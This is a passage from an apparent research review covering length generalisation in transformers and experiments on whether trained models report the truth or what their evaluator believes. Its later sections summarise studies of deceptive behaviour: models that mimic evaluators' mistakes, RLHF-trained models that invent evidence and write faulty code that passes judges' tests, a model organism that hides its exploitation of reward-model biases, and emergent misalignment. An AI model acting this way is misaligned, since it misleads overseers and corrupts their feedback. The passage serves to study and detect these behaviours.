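The proof works by elimination. The limit on the score leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so the learner discards it once the training data reach that length. The score doesn't depend on the network's width, so it isn't a count of gates.

To show that some tasks have no solution covered by the theorem, Huang and colleagues imagine splitting an input of 2N symbols between two people. If a task has such a solution, the person with the first half can tell the other everything relevant in about C log N bits, where C doesn't depend on N. But checking whether the two halves are identical takes about N bits. Similar arguments exclude copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers. One can still construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, but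 training is unlikely to extend it to longer ones.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. One set of tasks used 17 languages that finite-state machines can recognise. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. One of those four requires checking whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b", which a two-state machine can do.

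All these tasks are in TC0, and C-RASP predicted the results much better than circuit complexity did. Having a short Turing machine program did not guarantee success either. The fairest evidence comes from lengths 101 to 150, because the experimenters chose their training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100.

The theorem doesn't give the length at which the guarantee begins. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but reports a proof that no algorithm can compute a bound on that length for every C-RASP program.

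*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead measures the share of weight settings that solve a task exactly at length n. For a single-layer transformer of fixed width, this share stays roughly constant for returning the first symbol and shrinks like 1/(n log n) for a majority vote. It shrinks like 1/n³ for looking up the symbol at a given position, so making the input ten times longer cuts the share by a factor of about 1,000. For parity, the share is zero. In earlier experiments, tasks whose share shrinks faster were harder to extend to longer inputs. The analysis also suggested a design that slows the decline for looking up a symbol to 1/n. At ten times the training length, this design was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for the original. Like the learning coefficient, this measure is based on volume, so it doesn't require a program or a gate count.

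### Teaching a transformer to run any program

If one format works for parity and another for addition, a general format might work for every algorithm. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) had transformers write out a computation as a Turing machine performs it. Each line copies the previous one with a few small changes. To add 4324 and 139, for example, the network removes the last digits, 4 and 9, records the 3 and the carry from their sum, and repeats. They chose a position encoding already known to help with copying.

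Networks trained on numbers of up to 50 digits were 98% accurate at adding 100-digit numbers and 97% accurate at multiplying them by one- or three-digit numbers. Networks that learned gradient descent on up to 50 data points were over 95% accurate on 80 points, allowing for small rounding errors.

Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines with 5 states and 15 symbols. The networks predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than in training. But the test covered only single steps, and errors add up over a full run. A network that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Hou and colleagues acknowledged this, and that accuracy sometimes fell soon after inputs exceeded the training length.

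Kraus and colleagues showed that the obstacle is partly theoretical. With a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, C-RASP guarantees length generalisation only for tasks in TC0, even with a chain of thought. We therefore cannot expect training to extend the extra theoretical power of chains of thought to longer problems. Hou's format avoids part of this difficulty by forbidding repeated token sequences, but this also rules out some computations.

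Their own solution lets the set of symbols grow with the problem. Each cell of the tape gets a unique label, and the network records a cell's old and new values whenever it changes. The network can then work out a cell's contents by counting the recorded changes, without finding the latest one. They proved that a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine this way under the idealised learning procedure, with a text whose length is proportional to the input length plus the running time. In their experiments, labels alone let networks track five objects at 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the result.

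Other methods supply the missing loop differently. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer problems, and reports better results than its baselines. *The Imitation Game* (2025) trains large language models to imitate a Turing machine, unrolling loops into a sequence of written steps. In all these methods, people choose a format or architecture that makes the general rule easy to learn, so the results don't show that ordinary training favours such rules.

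### Writing a program or predicting the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared two ways of expressing a solution to the same puzzles, which come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the change that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

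They trained one language model to write a Python program for the change and another to predict the new grid directly. Both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model and learned from variations on hand-written puzzle solutions. The first model generated thousands of candidate programs and kept those that reproduced the examples. A combined system used these programs if there were any, and otherwise predicted the grid directly.

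The combined system can solve only puzzles that at least one method solves. Adding the two separate scores and subtracting the combined score therefore gives a rough upper limit on how many of the 400 test puzzles both methods solved.

| Version | Solved by program | Solved by prediction | Solved by the combination | Solved by both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100,000 generated puzzles | 75 | 61 | 106 | 30 |
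| Trained on the largest collection | 152 | 172 | 227 | 97 |

In the smaller version, each method failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Retraining with different random starting weights changed little, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction did better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. In the larger version, the sets of puzzles each method solved may overlap more, but there were still at least 55 that only programs solved and at least 75 that only direct prediction solved.

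This is good evidence that the language in which a learner expresses its solutions affects which puzzles it can solve. It doesn't directly compare a program prior with a circuit prior, because the program writer samples code that its training made likely instead of looking for the shortest. The examples still didn't fully determine the answer, since about 9% of the programs that fitted all of them were wrong on the new grid.

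The best combined system solved 56.75% of the puzzles, and the average person solved 60.2%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, put the best entries using only one method at around 40% and said that all the top-scoring entries combined the two. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on this first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, by July 2026. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, under the Foundation's standard test conditions, on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version in which people can solve every environment.

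## Tests of whether models learn the truth or the labeller, 2022 to 2026

Researchers test whether training produces the direct translator or the human simulator by setting up cases where they know both the truth and what the labeller will say. They usually train the model on examples where the two agree, or where the labels are mostly right, and then check which one it follows when they differ.

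### What feedback alone can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about this choice in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper describes the world as variables linked by cause and effect. Each question asks for the value of one variable, and an honest answer is the value the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards every answer that matches its own best guess. An agent that always gives that guess is called an evaluation simulator. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person. An agent is robustly capable in training if no other way of answering would earn more expected reward in any training situation.

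Friedl and colleagues' main example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's verdicts. Suppose a snippet contains a subtle bug and, using invented figures, the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the code is faulty but a 95% chance that the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" then earns the reward 95% of the time, and "faulty" only 5%. They call a mistake learnable if, as here, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

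Occasional random slips don't have this effect, because the most probable label is still the true one.

The theorem applies to an agent that can't score any higher in training. A learner with finite data may never reach that point, since a strong enough prior can outweigh a limited number of mistakes. The proof shows that the agent repeats the evaluator's predictable mistakes on the training distribution, but such an agent could still answer honestly on other kinds of questions, so the word "simulator" suggests more than the proof establishes.

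The second theorem assumes no mistakes in training. The engineer labels only code that is easy enough to judge correctly, and the agent later has to judge code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that says whether the code is correct and a simulator that says what the engineer would say both earn full reward on every training snippet. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce either one, may therefore produce the simulator. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome.

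With indifference defined this way, the second theorem nearly restates underdetermination, and its main value is that it makes the terms exact. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But the formal definition of a strategy includes the training algorithm, which can favour one agent over another even if they behave identically in training. A circuit prior would not be indifferent if developers could show that it excludes the simulator. If they could show only that it makes the simulator unlikely, they would still lack certainty, though that might be enough for them. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback could also go beyond behaviour by drawing on methods for interpreting a model's internals.

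Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly names one of these variables. The predictor's concepts therefore need no translation into human ones. The arguments about bits and gates were largely about the size of that translation, so the theorems don't help decide which answerer is simpler. The first theorem also assumes that answers affect nothing except the reward and that the best policy depends on the situation. Even then, it holds only for "almost all" environments. Friedl and colleagues concede that their evaluator is unrealistically good, because it has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information.

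### Models that err on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model has the knowledge to answer correctly but gives a different answer. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

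They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to score whether an answer is right. In the main tests, they trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. A probe could fit these examples by tracking either one, and the same ambiguity arises when a question-answerer is trained on reliable labels.

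A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Probes trained to predict Bob's own answers averaged 0.53 on these questions, and probes trained on correct answers averaged 0.87 on Alice's hard ones. The best method closed 75% of the gap between these two averages, which implies a score of about 0.79. It closed 81% of the gap for addition but only 49% for subtraction. When the questions were no harder than in training, it closed 89% overall.

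Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth even when the model's output was wrong, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training distribution as the best probe. This rule is a crude version of the 2021 proposal to penalise answerers that depend on late parts of the predictor's computation, and in these tests it favoured probes that followed the truth.

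But this was an easy case, because Bob's errors followed simple rules and fine-tuning had taught every model both the correct answers and the wrong ones. In the vault example, the predictor may compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true, in which case a preference for early layers would favour the human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues also tried Contrast Consistent Search, a 2022 method that trains a probe, mostly without labels, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. It closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This supports Christiano and colleagues' suspicion that consistency alone is not enough to identify the truth.

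Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, designed tests closer to the vault example. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, models train on measurements that stand in for some outcome. Researchers then test methods that use only training examples with accurate measurements to predict the outcome itself. A method that learned to report the measurements would fit these examples perfectly but fail once someone tampered with the measurements. Unlike the models with Alice and Bob, these models receive no fine-tuning on the true outcome, so a method may fail because the model doesn't know the answer. Roger and colleagues recommended that researchers working on better inductive biases test their ideas on such cases.

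In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to conceal that it does so. Four teams of people had investigated an earlier version. As with Bob's errors, researchers introduced the misbehaviour deliberately. They can use such models to test whether a method detects misbehaviour, but not whether ordinary training would have led to it.

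### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a weak model in place of the fallible human. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a far less capable model, at the level of GPT-2, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered. If the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% after training on correct labels, then GPT-4 has recovered half the gap if it scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels.

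The students regularly did better than their teachers, so they did not simply copy the labels. In the best result on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. With the figures above, that would be a score of about 84%, leaving six of the 30 points of avoidable error. This result required an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions. Plain fine-tuning left the student far short of its full abilities, and worked particularly badly for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

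Burns and colleagues got their best results on chess puzzles by training a chain of models of increasing strength, each on labels from the one before. For predicting preferences, they did best by first training the student on unlabelled text from the task. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) take the benefit of this extra training as evidence that a strong model corrects its teacher's mistakes when its prior makes the intended answer look simpler than those mistakes.

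A strong model may be more likely to copy the mistakes of human labellers than those of a small model. GPT-4's training gave it little incentive to learn how GPT-2 goes wrong, but a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting human errors.

Theorists have since worked out when a student should avoid its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training includes a heavier or different penalty, or training stops before it has absorbed all the errors. Several analyses relate the student's improvement to its misfit, which measures how far its predictions differ from the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the bound as

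student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a remainder that vanishes in an ideal case. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. A student that copies every label has a misfit of zero, so the bound doesn't promise any improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training the student for too long, because it then overfits the weak labels.

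Disagreeing with the teacher isn't always an improvement, however. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The teacher's labels are 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

| Truth | Teacher's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
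| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Both rows have the same inputs, labels and student, but training on the labels hurts in one case and helps in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies, but a limited number of correct labels can. In general, the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Li and Cai prove this for students that are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

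The same rule would disfavour the direct translator, because a predictor that models people well can represent human errors. Misfit measures disagreement, and Li and Cai's result depends on which functions the student can express, so these theories don't measure simplicity in bits or gates. Some analyses use the size of the weights instead. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one by Wu and Sahai in which each model is the smallest-norm solution that fits its labels. Depending on the set-up, the student either generalises or does no better than guessing.

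### More convincing or more correct?

A labeller's errors become more harmful when a model is trained to win the labeller's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a separate model of human judgement scores highly. They used seven-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

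Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. After RLHF, the judges approved the models' work more often, but the models' accuracy hardly ever improved. The judges also approved more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
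|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write faulty programs that still passed the judges' tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance here, which is a reason for caution about any method tested only on errors that researchers built in.

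But the story experiment may not have been a fair test. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to report the truth and can learn little except persuasion, because it usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check whether it did.

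Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in learning, but the other changes matter too.

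This seriously weakens the evidence from the story questions. But Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges, so it doesn't refute the whole paper. The original code also cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task, a smaller flaw. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, and according to a comment on *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, he still considers the set-up realistic. Chandna and colleagues reply that the earlier judges had other aids. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

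### Describing the evaluator to the model

If training tends to produce a simulator of the evaluator, one response is to use that simulator. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training and hope the model predicts what this evaluator would reward.

In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values of s are equally likely, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earn the same reward on average, so training a model without giving it s doesn't favour the truth. A model that is given s should learn to accept wrong answers only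 when s is above 1. At test time, the description of the evaluator gave a suggestibility of zero.

Models trained this way accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. Their accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without descriptions. The averages combine different outcomes, since the model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three.

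The other experiment trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as only indicative, partly because the grader and the model that wrote the training articles belong to the same family.

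In the code example, this means asking for the verdict of an engineer who never misses a bug. It could work well where the model can already predict what such an engineer would find, as with one-digit sums. But we can't tell from the training data whether the model is predicting the verdict of a perfect evaluator or just that of a somewhat stricter person, so the original underdetermination now applies to the choice of evaluator.

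### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can also be used to study which solution a model learns when several fit the data equally well. In *emergent misalignment*, a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. "Behave badly on this subject" and "behave badly" both fit the narrow data, but training often produces the second. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created new datasets and models for studying the effect, and noted that experts surveyed before the effect was published had found it highly unexpected.

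Two natural quantities for comparing these solutions are the norm, which is the size of the change each makes to the weights, and stability, which is how little the training loss rises when noise is added to that change. Weight decay favours a small norm, and stability is related to the volume of nearby settings that the learning coefficient describes.

Neither quantity is a program length or a circuit size, as the example of rescaled weights showed for the norm. Both solutions run on the same network with the same number of operations, so counting the architecture's operations can't distinguish them.

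The norm of a change is closer to the pointer in Christiano's argument, because it measures what training has to add to a model that already contains most of the solution. If a model already represents bad behaviour in general, switching it on everywhere may take a smaller change than switching it on for only one subject. The same reasoning could favour either question-answerer, depending on whether the truth or people's beliefs are easier to read from the model.

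### The test that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have varied a penalty on circuit size or computation and counted how often training produced each question-answerer. Mallen and colleagues came closest when they compared layers, but they varied how much of the network ran before the probe, and every probe was a single weighted sum. Burns and colleagues varied the teachers and the training methods, and Harris and colleagues varied what the model knew about its evaluator.

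The measurement-tampering benchmarks would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train answerers of different sizes, or with different penalties on computation, on examples where the measurements are accurate. They could then count how many answerers report the true outcome after tampering and how many report the measurements. They would need a stand-in for circuit size, because finding the smallest circuit for a realistic task is infeasible. They would also have to check whether the model that the answerer reads already computes the measurements, since the answerer could then copy them with hardly any gates of its own.
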